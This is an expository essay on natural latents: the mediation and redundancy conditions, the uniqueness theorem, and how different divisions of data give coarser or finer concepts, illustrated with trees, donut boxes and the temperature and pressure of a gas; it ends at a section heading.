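# Which natural latent does a human concept name? Choosing among levels of detail

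## Natural latents and the uniqueness theorem

A natural latent is a variable that carries all the information shared by several parts of the world, and no other information. The idea comes from the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell, whose paper *Natural Latents* (2025) presents it as a mathematical foundation for studying concepts, and in particular for asking when two minds that developed separately will have the same ones. The theory uses only probability and information theory. Its central result, a uniqueness theorem, is that any two natural latents over the same parts of the world contain the same information. But different parts can give different latents, and some latents are coarser than others, as the concept of a tree is coarser than the concept of a fir. The theorem therefore leaves open how a human word comes to name one of these latents rather than another.

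### Why uniqueness was wanted

Two models can make all the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known. It affects any claim that two people share a concept, because they could expect the same things to happen even if nothing in one person's picture of the world corresponded to anything in the other's.

In practice the correspondence seems to be common. Wentworth and Lorell cite engineers' success in merging separately trained neural networks, and the many human-readable concepts that researchers find inside such networks. More recently, in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several versions of a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, on different visual encoders. The capable versions developed geometrically similar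 internal structures, and the researchers could map the features of one version into another with only limited loss of performance. This is evidence that convergence happens, but it doesn't establish the conditions under which anyone could rely on it.

Language is a better case to reason from because we can count the possibilities. A one-megabyte image consists of 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8000000 possible images. A rule that answers "does this image contain a dog?" must give a yes or a no for each image, so there are 2^(2^8000000) possible rules. A learner who started with all those rules and gained one bit from each labelled image would need around 2^8000000 labelled images to find the right one. People mostly learn what "dog" means after someone has pointed at between one and five dogs and said the word. Allowing for borderline cases would change the count, but people would still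 need far fewer examples than this learner.

Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 candidate rules. Real pointing conveys somewhat more than a bare label, because the speaker picks the example, but not enough to close a gap this large. Wentworth and Lorell infer that learners do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. Learners already have a short list of candidates, and the examples only select from it.

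The list also has to be much the same for everybody, even though no two people learned "dog" from the same dogs. People must therefore be able to recover everything on it from different samples of the world. A theory that attached exactly one concept to each set of parts would largely explain where such a list comes from.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. To someone who knows this procedure, Alice's original and Bob's copy have only the green lines in common.

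In general, we divide the observed variables X into parts X1, ..., Xn and call the chosen set of parts the division. In the example, the two parts are Alice's finished picture, X1, and Bob's, X2. A latent Λ is a variable that a model adds to explain the parts. The modeler chooses how Λ relates to the parts but cannot change the probabilities of the parts themselves.

Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent of one another given the latent:

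P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ)

A latent that satisfies this condition is a mediator. The green lines are a mediator between the two pictures. Seeing Alice's picture helps a lot in guessing Bob's, but not for someone who already has the green lines, because the rest of her picture is purple scribble unrelated to his.

Redundancy, in its strong form, is the condition that one can work out the latent from any single part. There must be functions f1, ..., fn such that

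Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = ... = fn(Xn)

or, in terms of entropy, H(Λ | Xi) = 0 for every i. The quantity H(Λ | Xi) is the average number of bits one still needs in order to specify Λ after seeing the part Xi. The green lines meet this condition too, because either picture shows all of them. There is also a weak form, which asks only that one can work out the latent from all the parts but any one. A die of unknown bias brings out the difference. Any 999 out of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, whereas a single roll gives hardly any estimate at all. When there are only two parts the strong and the weak form coincide, since leaving out one part leaves exactly one.

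A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. A latent fails mediation if it contains too little information and fails redundancy if it contains too much. Alice's whole picture is a mediator, but it fails redundancy because it includes her purple lines, which nobody can recover from Bob's picture. The number of green lines satisfies redundancy because anyone can count them in either picture, but it fails mediation because a person who knows only the number can still learn from Alice's picture where the lines sit in Bob's.

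An exact natural latent may not exist. For three flips of a coin with unknown bias, strong redundancy requires a value that can be read off each flip separately and is always the same. Since every sequence of heads and tails is possible, only a constant meets that requirement. But a constant does not make the flips independent, because two heads in a row are still a reason to expect a third. Wentworth and Lorell state the general rule that an exact natural latent requires a deterministic constraint between the parts, meaning some quantity for which f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and that the parts must be independent given that quantity. A copied drawing provides such a constraint. Most of the world does so only roughly, so the natural latents of practical interest usually satisfy the two conditions within some error tolerance, though the exact case is enough to show the logic.

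### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The uniqueness of natural latents follows from a theorem about two latents over the same parts. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant over those parts, then Λ′ is a function of Λ, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

The proof has a formal half and an intuitive half, which treats the mediator as the only pipe between X1 and X2. The value of Λ′ is available at both ends of the pipe and is always the same at both. Since the ends have no other connection, that value must have come through the pipe, and anyone who could inspect the pipe's contents would find it there.

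*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* turns this picture into a short argument with diagrams. Mediation corresponds to the diagram

X1 ← Λ → X2

in which X1 and X2 have no link except through Λ. Because Λ′ is a function of X1, one may hang a copy of Λ′ on X1 and the diagram remains true. Nothing elsewhere in the diagram can add any information about Λ′ to what X1 already provides. The same holds at the other end, so one may hang a second copy on X2:

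Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′

Marginalizing out X1 and X2 leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which means that the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ. The copies are always equal, so if more than one value of Λ′ were possible given Λ, learning one copy would reveal the other, and they would not be independent. Therefore Λ determines Λ′.

The same theorem has a proof in terms of entropy, which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers as a more compact alternative. A mediator contains all the information that the parts have in common, while a redundant variable contains only information that they have in common. In the exact case the argument comes down to one line:

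H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

Here I(X1; X2 | Λ) is the information that X1 and X2 still share given Λ, which mediation requires to be zero. X1 and X2 both contain Λ′, so any uncertainty about Λ′ that remained given Λ would be part of this shared information.

The argument needs redundancy over only two parts, and any two are sufficient, even when the division has many. Readers of Lorell and Wentworth's *Natural Latents* worked this out in the discussion below the forum version. Redundancy over one part is not enough, because every latent, including a constant, would trivially be a mediator, and every function of that part would trivially be redundant. The theorem would then imply that a constant determines every function of that part.

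### Smallest, largest and unique

Now suppose Λ is a natural latent, so it is both a mediator and redundant. Applying the theorem with Λ in a different role each time gives three corollaries.

Because Λ is redundant, any other mediator determines it. Every mediator therefore contains at least the information in Λ, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. For example, if a visitor takes notes on Alice's picture to predict Bob's, and the notes leave out nothing relevant, she can reconstruct the green lines from them, however much other detail she recorded.

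Since Λ is a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so a natural latent is also the largest redundant variable. For example, the number of green lines, their average length and the position of the longest one are all visible in both pictures, and they all follow from the green lines themselves.

If two latents are both natural over the same parts, each determines the other. They are isomorphic, meaning that they carry the same information, perhaps in different notation. For example, one person may record the endpoints of the green lines in centimetres, and another may record their midpoints and lengths in inches, along with their angles, but in the theory these count as the same latent.

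Uniqueness depends on the strict definition of redundancy above, where the latent is a function of the parts. A looser definition requires only that no part adds information about the latent beyond what another part provides. Under that definition, one can attach the result of an unrelated coin toss to the green lines and the combination still qualifies, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains (∃ means "there exists"). Latents with different tosses attached would not be isomorphic. In the exact case, though, whenever a natural latent with noise exists, one without noise exists too, and the uniqueness theorem applies to the one without noise.

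Wentworth and Lorell take the first two corollaries as reasons to expect natural latents in many kinds of mind. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend on any single input will tend to keep track of the largest redundant variable. They offer these arguments as intuition and do not prove them. The first argument, which relies on limited memory, fits the concept of a dog poorly. The general properties of dogs include the dog genome, about 1.2 gigabytes that no one memorises, yet people still seem to organise their thinking around dogs. The redundancy argument fits this case better, since it is about people who see different dogs and still have to understand one another.

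### When two agents can translate

The main result in *Natural Latents* applies all this to two agents. Imagine that Carol and Dan each build a model of the pictures on the wall. They agree on the predictions, in that both assign the same probability to every possible pair of pictures:

P(X1, X2 | Carol's model) = P(X1, X2 | Dan's model)

Carol and Dan also agree on the parts, which are Alice's picture and Bob's. Each adds a latent that is a mediator in their own model, and they may disagree about everything else in the world. Carol wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Dan's, without knowing which mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

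The "if" direction again follows from the first corollary. Dan's latent is a mediator, and Carol's, being natural, is the smallest mediator, so Dan's latent determines Carol's.

The "only if" holds because Dan could use either picture as his latent. Alice's picture, X1, is a mediator between itself and Bob's picture, X2, because given X1, X2 cannot add any information about X1, so the two are independent. Carol's guarantee covers every mediator, so her latent must be a function of X1. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X2. If it included even one of Alice's purple lines, Dan could not supply that line from Bob's picture alone. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

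With three or more parts, a single part is generally no longer a mediator. All the parts but one, taken together, still are, because only one part remains uncertain once the others are known. The same reasoning then yields redundancy in its weak form.

The theorem guarantees only that Carol's latent is a function of Dan's, not the reverse. Dan may know much that Carol's latent leaves out, and he does if he uses the whole of Alice's picture. The two latents are isomorphic only when Dan's is natural too. The premise that Carol's latent is a mediator is also necessary, as a commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out. Without it, she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent and so always translates, but has no content. The requirement that predictions be equal is a more serious restriction. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two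 sets of predictions differ very slightly but the natural latents differ enormously.

Within those limits, the result is useful because Carol need not know anything about how Dan thinks. Dan might be a scientist of the next century. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the dependence between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory can be expressed in the new one. Dan might also be an AI system. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, covers natural latents because of this case. It calls them "a first answer" to whether models that predict identically must have internal variables that translate into one another.

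Carol and Dan easily agreed on the parts because there are two frames on the wall. Wentworth and Lorell assume such an agreement, and they acknowledge that speakers still face the hard work of finding out "which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world". A parent who points at a fir and says "tree" gives the child a word and an example, but doesn't show which parts to consider. The parts could be the individual firs in the wood or the various kinds of tree, including fir. The theorem allows at most one natural latent for each division into parts, up to isomorphism, but it doesn't favour any division, so it doesn't determine which of those latents the word names.

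## How different divisions of the same data give coarser and finer latents

Firs are trees, so anyone who knows everything that firs have in common also knows everything that trees have in common. The coarser concept, "tree", is therefore a function of the finer one, "fir", but not the reverse. People use both words, so if words name natural latents, each concept should be natural over some parts of the world. The uniqueness theorem implies that they can't be natural over the same parts.

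### Two nested latents need two divisions

Suppose the coarser latent Γ and the finer latent Λ are both exactly natural over the parts X1, ..., Xn. Then Γ is a mediator and Λ is redundant. A mediator determines every redundant variable, so Λ would be a function of Γ, which contradicts Λ being finer. So either Γ leaves some dependence between the parts unexplained, or Λ contains information that is missing from at least one part.

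A second level therefore needs a second division. We can make one from existing parts in two simple ways, by leaving some out or by grouping several into a larger part, called a block. Neither gives a new latent if the original parts already have a natural latent in the strong sense.

To see why, suppose Λ is such a latent over X1, ..., Xn, and we leave out some parts but keep at least two. Each remaining part still determines Λ, so redundancy holds. Summing over the values of the missing parts removes their factors from the product P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ) and leaves the other factors unchanged. The remaining parts are therefore still independent given Λ, so mediation holds too.

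Now group the parts into blocks B1, ..., Bm, with at least two blocks. Every block contains at least one of the original parts, and that part determines Λ, so redundancy holds again. For mediation, we collect the factors that belong to each block:

P(B1, ..., Bm | Λ) = P(B1 | Λ) × ... × P(Bm | Λ)

So Λ is natural over every subset of two or more parts and under every grouping into two or more blocks. By uniqueness, it is the only natural latent in each case, up to isomorphism. If a hundred artists copied Alice's green lines and added purple lines of their own, you could recover the green lines from any two of their pictures, or from any two stacks of them.

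This persistence result implies that two divisions built from the same parts can give non-isomorphic latents, and therefore different levels, only if the full set of parts has no strong natural latent.

The converse fails, because every pair of parts can have the same natural latent even when the full set has none. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let X3 be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the variables are independent, so the natural latent of every pair is a constant. By persistence, a natural latent over all three would also be a constant, but a constant does not make all three independent, since any two determine the third. If we group X1 and X2 into one block, that block and X3 have a 1-bit latent, which is X3 itself.

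Grouping has a similar effect for ordinary objects. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a research proposal from September 2025, gives the example of a dog. No single atom is enough to identify the dog it belongs to as a dog, but the head, a paw or a strand of DNA is. "Dog" can therefore be redundant over blocks of atoms but not over individual atoms.

### Four trees

A small model shows every case. There are four trees, of which T1 and T2 are firs and T3 and T4 are acacias. The observer knows which is which but has yet to learn what trees are like. Let G be 2 bits about trees in general, such as the answers to two yes-or-no questions that have the same answer for every tree. Let S1 be 3 bits about firs, S2 be 3 bits about acacias, and N1 to N4 be private noise, such as each tree's broken branches:

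T1 = (G, S1, N1)  
T2 = (G, S1, N2)  
T3 = (G, S2, N3)  
T4 = (G, S2, N4)

All these sources of information are independent, and one can read each source off any tree that contains it.

For any division of these trees, if each source appears either in all the parts or in only one, then the sources that appear in all the parts together form a natural latent. They are redundant because any part shows them, and they are a mediator because, once we know them, each part has only its own independent sources left.

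If instead some source appears in two parts but is missing from a third, there is no strong natural latent. By persistence, such a latent would have to be isomorphic both to the latent over the two parts that contain the source and to the latent over one of those parts and the third. The first includes the source and the second does not, and since the source is independent of all the others, the two cannot carry the same information.

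The rule gives the following results.

| Parts | Natural latent | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | (G, S1) | 5 bits | Only N1 and N2 remain |
| T1 and T3 | G | 2 bits | S1 and S2 each appear in one part |
| T1, T2, T3 and T4 | None | – | S1 appears in two parts out of four |
| {T1, T2} and {T3, T4} | G | 2 bits | Each species lies wholly in one block |
| {T1, T3} and {T2, T4} | (G, S1, S2) | 8 bits | Both blocks contain both species |
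| T1 and {T2, T3, T4} | (G, S1) | 5 bits | Only the firs lie on both sides |

The four separate trees are far from having a natural latent. Any variable that is redundant over all four is also redundant over T1 and T3, so it is a function of their natural latent, G. Any mediator over all four also mediates between the two firs and between the two acacias, so it determines (G, S1) and (G, S2). The largest redundant variable is therefore G, with 2 bits, and the smallest mediator is (G, S1, S2), with 8. A natural latent would have to be both redundant and a mediator. G is not a mediator, because even when G is known, each fir gives 3 bits of information about the other, as does each acacia. (G, S1, S2) is not redundant, because any single tree leaves 3 of its 8 bits undetermined.

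### How the levels are ordered

The four latents in this model form a diamond, with the finest at the top:

```
              (G, S1, S2)            8 bits
               /       \
         (G, S1)      (G, S2)        5 bits each
               \       /
                   G                 2 bits
```

Each latent is a function of any latent above it that is connected to it by a line or chain of lines. Neither of the two middle latents is a function of the other, since knowing what firs are like does not reveal what is peculiar to acacias. The levels therefore form only a partial order and cannot all be ranked from coarsest to finest.

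There are far fewer latents than divisions, so many choices of parts lead to the same concept, although the choice still matters. Some or all of the four trees can be divided into two or more parts in 36 ways. The 11 divisions with three or four parts have no strong natural latent. The 25 with two parts all have one, because each source must then appear in both parts or in only one. Nine of the 25 give G, seven give (G, S1), seven give (G, S2) and two give (G, S1, S2).

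Adding trees to one or both parts of a two-part division can make the latent finer or leave it unchanged, but can't make it coarser. Anything we could read off both of the old parts, we can still read off both of the new ones, so the old latent remains redundant. The new natural latent is the largest redundant variable, so it determines the old one. If we start with T1 and T3 and add to each side the other tree of the same species, the latent remains G. If we instead put T4 with T1 and T2 with T3, the latent grows to 8 bits.

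Some divisions cut across each other. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives the example of a machine built from gears and pulleys. Grouping a gear with the other components of its module leads to latents about what the machine is doing, while grouping it with other gears leads to latents about what gears are like. Both kinds of latent come from the same physical pieces, but neither is coarser than the other.

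### "Tree" as a latent over species

Forum discussions of the theory make the same point informally with firs and trees. The information shared by firs does not make acacias independent of one another, because it omits what is special to acacias. There is therefore no natural latent over all individual trees, which raises the question of what "tree" could be a natural latent over.

The proposed answer is to use the species-level latents as the parts. In the model these are (G, S1) for firs and (G, S2) for acacias. Either one determines G, and given G, only the independent sources S1 and S2 remain. So G is the natural latent over the two species latents, which we can call a second-order latent.

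In this model a second-order latent gives the same result as grouping the trees by species, but the two methods can differ. Suppose the fir T1 and the acacia T3 grow on the same hillside, and both also reflect a further source H, which describes the hillside's soil. The latent between the two species blocks is then (G, H). The second-order latent is still G, because T2 and T4 do not contain H and so neither species latent includes it. Second-order latents thus filter out accidental links between individuals. In general, a second-order latent is a function of the natural latent over the corresponding blocks, because each block determines its own species latent.

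The construction also works with more species. If elms have an independent source S3, then G is a strong natural latent over all three species latents, and by persistence any two species are enough to find it. The construction fails when some species share something that the others lack. Suppose we add spruces, which share conifer traits with firs. The fir and spruce latents then contain traits that the acacia and elm latents lack, so all four together have no natural latent. We need another level, "conifer", between "fir" and "tree". Repeating this reasoning could give a hierarchy from individuals through subspecies, species and trees to plants and living things, with an extra level wherever only some members of a set share something.

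Someone who has seen only firs cannot find these levels. Every division of their data gives (G, S1), and nothing in the data separates the 2 bits that hold for every tree from the 3 that hold only for firs. They know G and may well use "tree" for all 5 bits, but their concept will not fit an acacia.

### Strong and weak redundancy select different levels

The four separate trees have no natural latent under strong redundancy, but they have one under weak redundancy, which leaves out only one tree at a time. Any three trees include at least one fir and one acacia, so they reveal (G, S1, S2). Given those 8 bits, only private noise remains, so the trees are independent.

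This weak natural latent is also unique. Once we fix the value of any mediator, the trees vary independently. A weakly redundant variable does not change when we change one tree, because the other three already determine it. By changing one tree at a time, we can get from any possible set of four trees to any other without changing the variable, so the mediator determines it. Since a weak natural latent is both a mediator and weakly redundant, any two over the same parts determine each other, as strong ones do.

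Choosing the strength of the redundancy condition therefore also means choosing a level of detail. Strong redundancy keeps only the sources that appear in every part, while weak redundancy keeps those that appear in at least two. Intermediate conditions are also possible, such as requiring that the latent can be worked out from any two trees. Here that condition allows only G, since two firs provide no information about acacias. A reader observed in the discussion of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* that weak redundancy is redundancy over overlapping groups of parts, which here are the four possible sets of three trees.

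Unlike a strong natural latent, a weak one can shrink when we leave out or group parts of the data. If we leave out T4, the weak latent over the other three trees shrinks to (G, S1), because only one acacia is left. If we group the trees by species, it shrinks to G. Grouping doesn't shrink the latent when the parts have only one thing in common. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two blocks of 500, which gives much better error bounds. The latent is the bias either way, because no subgroup of rolls shares anything beyond the bias.

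Most everyday categories have subgroups, and this leads to an objection. Under weak redundancy, a latent for "human" over all individual people would contain the characteristic traits of every subgroup with more than one member, since those traits could still be inferred after leaving out any one person. This latent would make people approximately independent of one another, but it would contain far more than anyone means by "human". Likewise, in the tree model with 100 species of at least two trees each and 3 bits for each species, the weak latent has 302 bits, of which only 2 hold for trees in general.

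The objection also applies to a common method for defining concepts such as "dog". The method uses large random samples of dogs as the parts, because a single dog may have three legs and so one cannot learn from it that dogs usually have four. Random samples mix the breeds, just as the blocks {T1, T3} and {T2, T4} mix the species. The resulting natural latent is at the fine end of the order because it includes whatever is typical of each breed that is well represented in both samples.

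One response is to drop mediation and look only for what the members of a category share. Over the four trees this gives G, the largest redundant variable, without first sorting them by species. Every mediator still determines G, so G would still translate between observers. But G would not explain why two firs resemble each other more than a fir resembles an acacia, and if we read the condition strictly, a single three-legged dog removes four-leggedness from what dogs share. Keeping mediation and changing the division avoids the first problem. Taking species latents as the parts gives G exactly, but it requires someone to have already found the species.

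### Which features of each object count

So far each part has been a whole tree or a group of whole trees. We can also choose which features of an object to include in the data. Rimon raised this issue with a puzzle about donuts. Every day someone takes one donut from each of three boxes. The donuts are big or small, and vanilla or chocolate. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Rimon asked whether the extra link between boxes 1 and 2 means that there is no natural latent, despite the common size ratio.

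A ratio can't be estimated from one donut, so each part here is a large box of donuts. We assume the observer doesn't know the ratios in advance, because if they did, the donuts would be independent from the start and there would be no dependence to explain. As with the two firs and the acacia, boxes 1 and 2 share the size ratio and a flavour ratio, while box 3 shares only the size ratio with them. By the rule above, the three whole boxes have no strong natural latent.

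If we record only sizes, however, the size ratio is natural over all three boxes. If we record only flavours, there is again no strong natural latent, because two boxes share a ratio that the third lacks. Only the choice of features differs between these cases. Similarly, an observer who records only the tree traits covered by G would find G natural over all four individuals and have no reason to sort them into species.

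Rimon also mentions that none of the boxes has ever contained a tennis ball. All the boxes share this fact, but it adds nothing to the latent for an observer who is already certain of it, because a certain fact has zero entropy.

This freedom makes it possible to construct latents for categories that nobody would recognise. Even car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers probably have some feature in common, and recording only that feature could produce a latent for the whole collection. One suggested safeguard is to distrust a latent if the chosen features contain only a small fraction of the information in the whole objects. This would rule out the worst cases, but it would also count against very general concepts, which by their nature cover little of each object. A better test is whether many different sets of features lead to the same latent. A dog's fur, bark and genome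 all do, for example, so it hardly matters which of them an observer studies. Size and flavour fail this test for the donuts, so the latent an observer finds depends on which of the two they record.

### What the observer already knows

A latent can also depend on background knowledge. If B is the background, mediation requires the parts to be independent given Λ and B together, and redundancy requires that one can work out Λ from any single part together with B:

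P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ, B) = P(X1 | Λ, B) × ... × P(Xn | Λ, B)

Λ = fi(Xi, B) for every i

Suppose we divide a wooden chair into small pieces at one moment. Someone who knows the chair's shape can work out where all the other pieces are from the position and orientation of one. The small vibrations that remain are roughly independent, so the position and orientation of the whole chair are approximately a natural latent over the pieces. Someone who doesn't know the shape can't work out where the seat is from a piece of one leg, so redundancy fails.

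Now take the parts to be the whole chair at widely separated times. Between those times people have moved it around, so its position at one time says little about its position at another. What persists is the shape, which one can measure at any of these times, and it is the natural latent over them. The same data, the positions of the pieces over time, therefore give position when we divide them by piece and shape when we divide them by time, and neither is a function of the other. Heat and sound complicate the picture, because neighbouring pieces share warmth and vibrate together. One can add temperature and acoustics to the background, and position and orientation are then natural given both. (A gas raises the same questions of division and background, with temperature and pressure as the candidates.)

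Background knowledge can create a latent where there was none. Given S1 and S2, the four separate trees have only G left in common, so G becomes a strong natural latent over all four. Given G, the natural latent over the two firs is S1 and has 3 bits instead of 5.

Knowing more can also create redundancy. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives the example of a dog's head, which doesn't by itself show that an object is a dog, because the object could be a statue or an artificial chimera. Once we know that the object is an ordinary animal, its head, its DNA and its bark are each enough to show that it is a dog.

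The same proposal builds a whole hierarchy out of conditional latents. For every subset of the observed variables, it collects the information that all members of the subset share, then removes whatever a larger subset containing it already accounts for, and discards any subset that has nothing left. The four trees have 15 non-empty subsets, and 7 of them keep some information: all four trees together keep G, the firs keep S1, the acacias keep S2, and each tree keeps its own noise. Each piece of information is an "abstraction factor", and the factors of larger subsets stand above those of the smaller subsets they contain. (Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also labels latents by sets of variables.)

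Each factor is natural over the things directly below it, given any other factors above those things. For example, S1 is natural over the two firs given G. Only G lies above the species latents, so it is natural over them without any conditioning and is again the second-order latent. But a factor on its own need not correspond to a concept. S1 might record that leaves are narrower than usual, which means little to someone who does not know what is usual for a tree. The concept of a fir requires both factors, (G, S1).

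The proposal assumes that one can separate such factors cleanly, at least approximately, and it acknowledges that checking every subset is computationally intractable. Even forty trees have more than a trillion subsets.

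## Temperature, pressure and the microstate of a gas

A gas is a good test of the theory because physicists have already named most of what its parts have in common, so nobody has to search through trillions of subsets to find it. For one way of dividing a gas into parts, the natural latent excludes variables with too much or too little detail. Dividing similar material differently makes a different variable natural.

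### One gas in a sealed box

Suppose a rigid, insulated box contains a known amount of gas near equilibrium, at a temperature the observer doesn't know. The microstate of the gas is the position and momentum of every molecule. Our parts are the microstates of several chunks of the gas that are far apart and each contain a great many molecules.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent over these chunks. It is redundant because we can measure it precisely in any of them. It is a mediator because, once we know the temperature, the arrangement of molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about the arrangement in another. Total energy is an equally good latent, since temperature and energy are functions of each other for a known amount of gas in a known volume.

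Two other variables each meet only one of the two conditions for a natural latent. The microstate of the whole gas is a mediator, because someone who knows where every molecule is has nothing left to learn about any chunk. But it is far from redundant, since nobody can work out the positions of molecules at one end of the box from a chunk at the other. The answer to "is the gas above 50 °C?" is redundant, because we can work it out from any chunk, except when the temperature is so close to 50 °C that small fluctuations matter. But it is not a mediator. If we know only that the gas is above 50 °C and then find one chunk at 80 °C, we learn that the other chunks are at 80 °C too.

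The three variables are nested as the theorem on mediators and redundant variables requires. The microstate determines the temperature, and the temperature determines whether the gas is above 50 °C. Less obvious mediators also determine the temperature. For example, two chunks can influence each other only through the gas between them, so the full history of that gas is a mediator, and anyone who knew it could work out the temperature.

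The chunks have to be large and well separated. Single molecules would not satisfy redundancy, because one molecule's speed is a poor guide to the temperature, just as one flip is a poor guide to a coin's bias. Mediation would fail if the chunks touched, because molecules near the boundary collide with one another. Many sets of large, well-separated chunks give the same latent, and by the persistence result any two chunks from such a set are enough.

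The parts can also be microstates of the whole isolated gas at widely separated times. Energy is again the natural latent, because the gas conserves it while collisions scramble nearly everything else.

### Pistons and thermal contact

The latent changes when the gas can interact with its surroundings or with another body:

| Parts | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Distant chunks of gas in a sealed box of known volume and contents | Temperature |
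| Distant chunks of gas in a working piston | Temperature and pressure |
| Two gases whose pistons push on each other | Pressure |
| Two bodies in thermal contact | Temperature |

In a working piston, the outside world can heat or cool the gas, compress it, and let some of it in or out. The observer therefore no longer knows its density, and temperature alone is not a mediator. At a given temperature, a dense chunk is still a reason to expect the other chunks to be dense. The natural latent must include temperature T, pressure P and density ρ, which we measure in moles per unit volume. For an ideal gas these obey

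P = ρRT

where R is a constant. Any two of the three fix the third, so (T, P), (T, ρ) and (P, ρ) are isomorphic. The equation also clarifies the case of the sealed box. There the observer knew ρ, so pressure and temperature were functions of each other and counted as the same latent.

The pair (T, P) is a natural latent only over chunks of gas at one moment, because people can heat or compress the gas between moments. If the piston is airtight and outsiders change the gas's temperature and volume unpredictably, only the amount of gas persists over long periods, so that amount is the natural latent over widely separated times.

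Suppose two pistons of the same radius push on each other, with a different gas behind each. Near equilibrium the gases have the same pressure, P, but their temperatures, T1 and T2, can differ. We take the two whole gases as the parts and assume the observer has no reason to expect T1 and T2 to be related. Pressure is then the natural latent, since it can be measured in either gas and is all they share. Within the first gas, the latent over distant chunks is still (P, T1), and within the second it is (P, T2).

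This arrangement has the same structure as the four trees. If we take two chunks from each gas, P corresponds to what all the trees have in common, T1 to what is specific to firs and T2 to what is specific to acacias. The four separate chunks have no strong natural latent, and the available levels again form a diamond, with (P, T1, T2) at the top and P at the bottom. If the radii differed, the pistons would balance at equal forces but different pressures, so the latent would be the force. An observer who knew both radii could still work out the force from either pressure.

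For thermal contact, we let two bodies exchange energy but keep their volumes and contents fixed. The total energy E = E1 + E2 is constant, and the bodies settle at the division of energy that makes their total entropy, S1(E1) + S2(E2), as large as possible. At that point, moving a little energy from one to the other no longer changes the total, so

dS1/dE1 = dS2/dE2

Physicists define the common value as 1/T, so the bodies have the same temperature even if one is a gas and the other a block of iron. Temperature alone is the natural latent, because we can determine it from either body and, if nothing else links them, their other properties are independent once we know it.

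### The division that matches the word "temperature"

The everyday word "temperature" best matches the natural latent of objects in thermal contact. People use it for soup, iron, air and the human body, and they measure it by putting a thermometer in contact with the object. Chunks of gas in a piston would not yield this concept on their own, because their natural latent also includes pressure.

The zeroth law of thermodynamics concerns the same kind of contact. According to this law, if bodies A and B are each in thermal equilibrium with a third body C, they are also in equilibrium with each other. Bodies in equilibrium therefore form classes, and one can give each class a label, its temperature, that one can work out from the state of any member:

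T = fA(XA) = fB(XB) = fC(XC)

This has the same form as strong redundancy. Each body has its own function, which takes the length of the column for a mercury thermometer and the pressure for a gas of fixed volume and amount, but all the functions give the same result. Like the uniqueness theorem, the law leaves the numerical scale open, so Celsius and Fahrenheit work equally well.

The zeroth law implies that bodies in thermal equilibrium share a temperature, but it does not establish mediation, because they may share other properties too. If two gases are separated by a sliding wall that conducts heat, they also share a pressure, and the natural latent is again (T, P). Temperature is a natural latent on its own only when the contact lets energy through as heat and leaves the pressures unrelated.

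### Isomorphism and the components of a latent

We can't pick temperature out of the pair (T, P) without looking at a second division, because isomorphic variables can split the same information into different components. The pair (P, ρ) contains the same information as (T, P), but temperature is not one of its components and has to be calculated as P/(ρR). With suitable units, we could also record the sum and the difference of temperature and pressure. The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one list of components over another.

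Physicists use the same freedom. Shalizi and Moore note in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, grouping microstates by pressure and volume gives exactly the same classes as grouping them by temperature and entropy. The choice of which pair to record is a matter of convenience.

We need thermal contact to single out temperature, and pistons or something equivalent to single out pressure. A commenter on the theory raised a similar difficulty about reading concepts out of an AI system. Even if "good" is a natural latent, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and a trained model may contain a function that mixes the two. Finding the shared information would then not be enough to isolate the part people mean by "good".

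### How freezing changes the latent

If we cool the gas until it becomes a rigid solid, its pieces still have a common temperature. But temperature and pressure no longer mediate between them, because the pieces also share a position and orientation, as the pieces of the wooden chair do. The solid also keeps its shape, so its shape is a natural latent across time, which the gas lacked.

Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change that alters which variables are natural, and so what one has to calculate from each chunk. Freezing does this, whereas warming a gas changes only the value of its natural latent.

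The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, shows the same effect. It is a large grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, so their natural latent is a constant. When it is strong, most of the magnets line up, and the majority direction becomes the natural latent because one can read it off any large region. At the transition between the two cases, correlations fall off so slowly with distance that moving the regions further apart helps much less, and both the constant and the majority direction can be poor approximations.

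Freezing has less effect on the latent between two bodies in thermal contact. Ice and the water around it exchange energy until their temperatures are equal, just as two gases do. People also keep using the word "temperature" for a substance after it has frozen, which is a further reason to associate the word with thermal contact.

### Jaynes and the variables an experimenter controls

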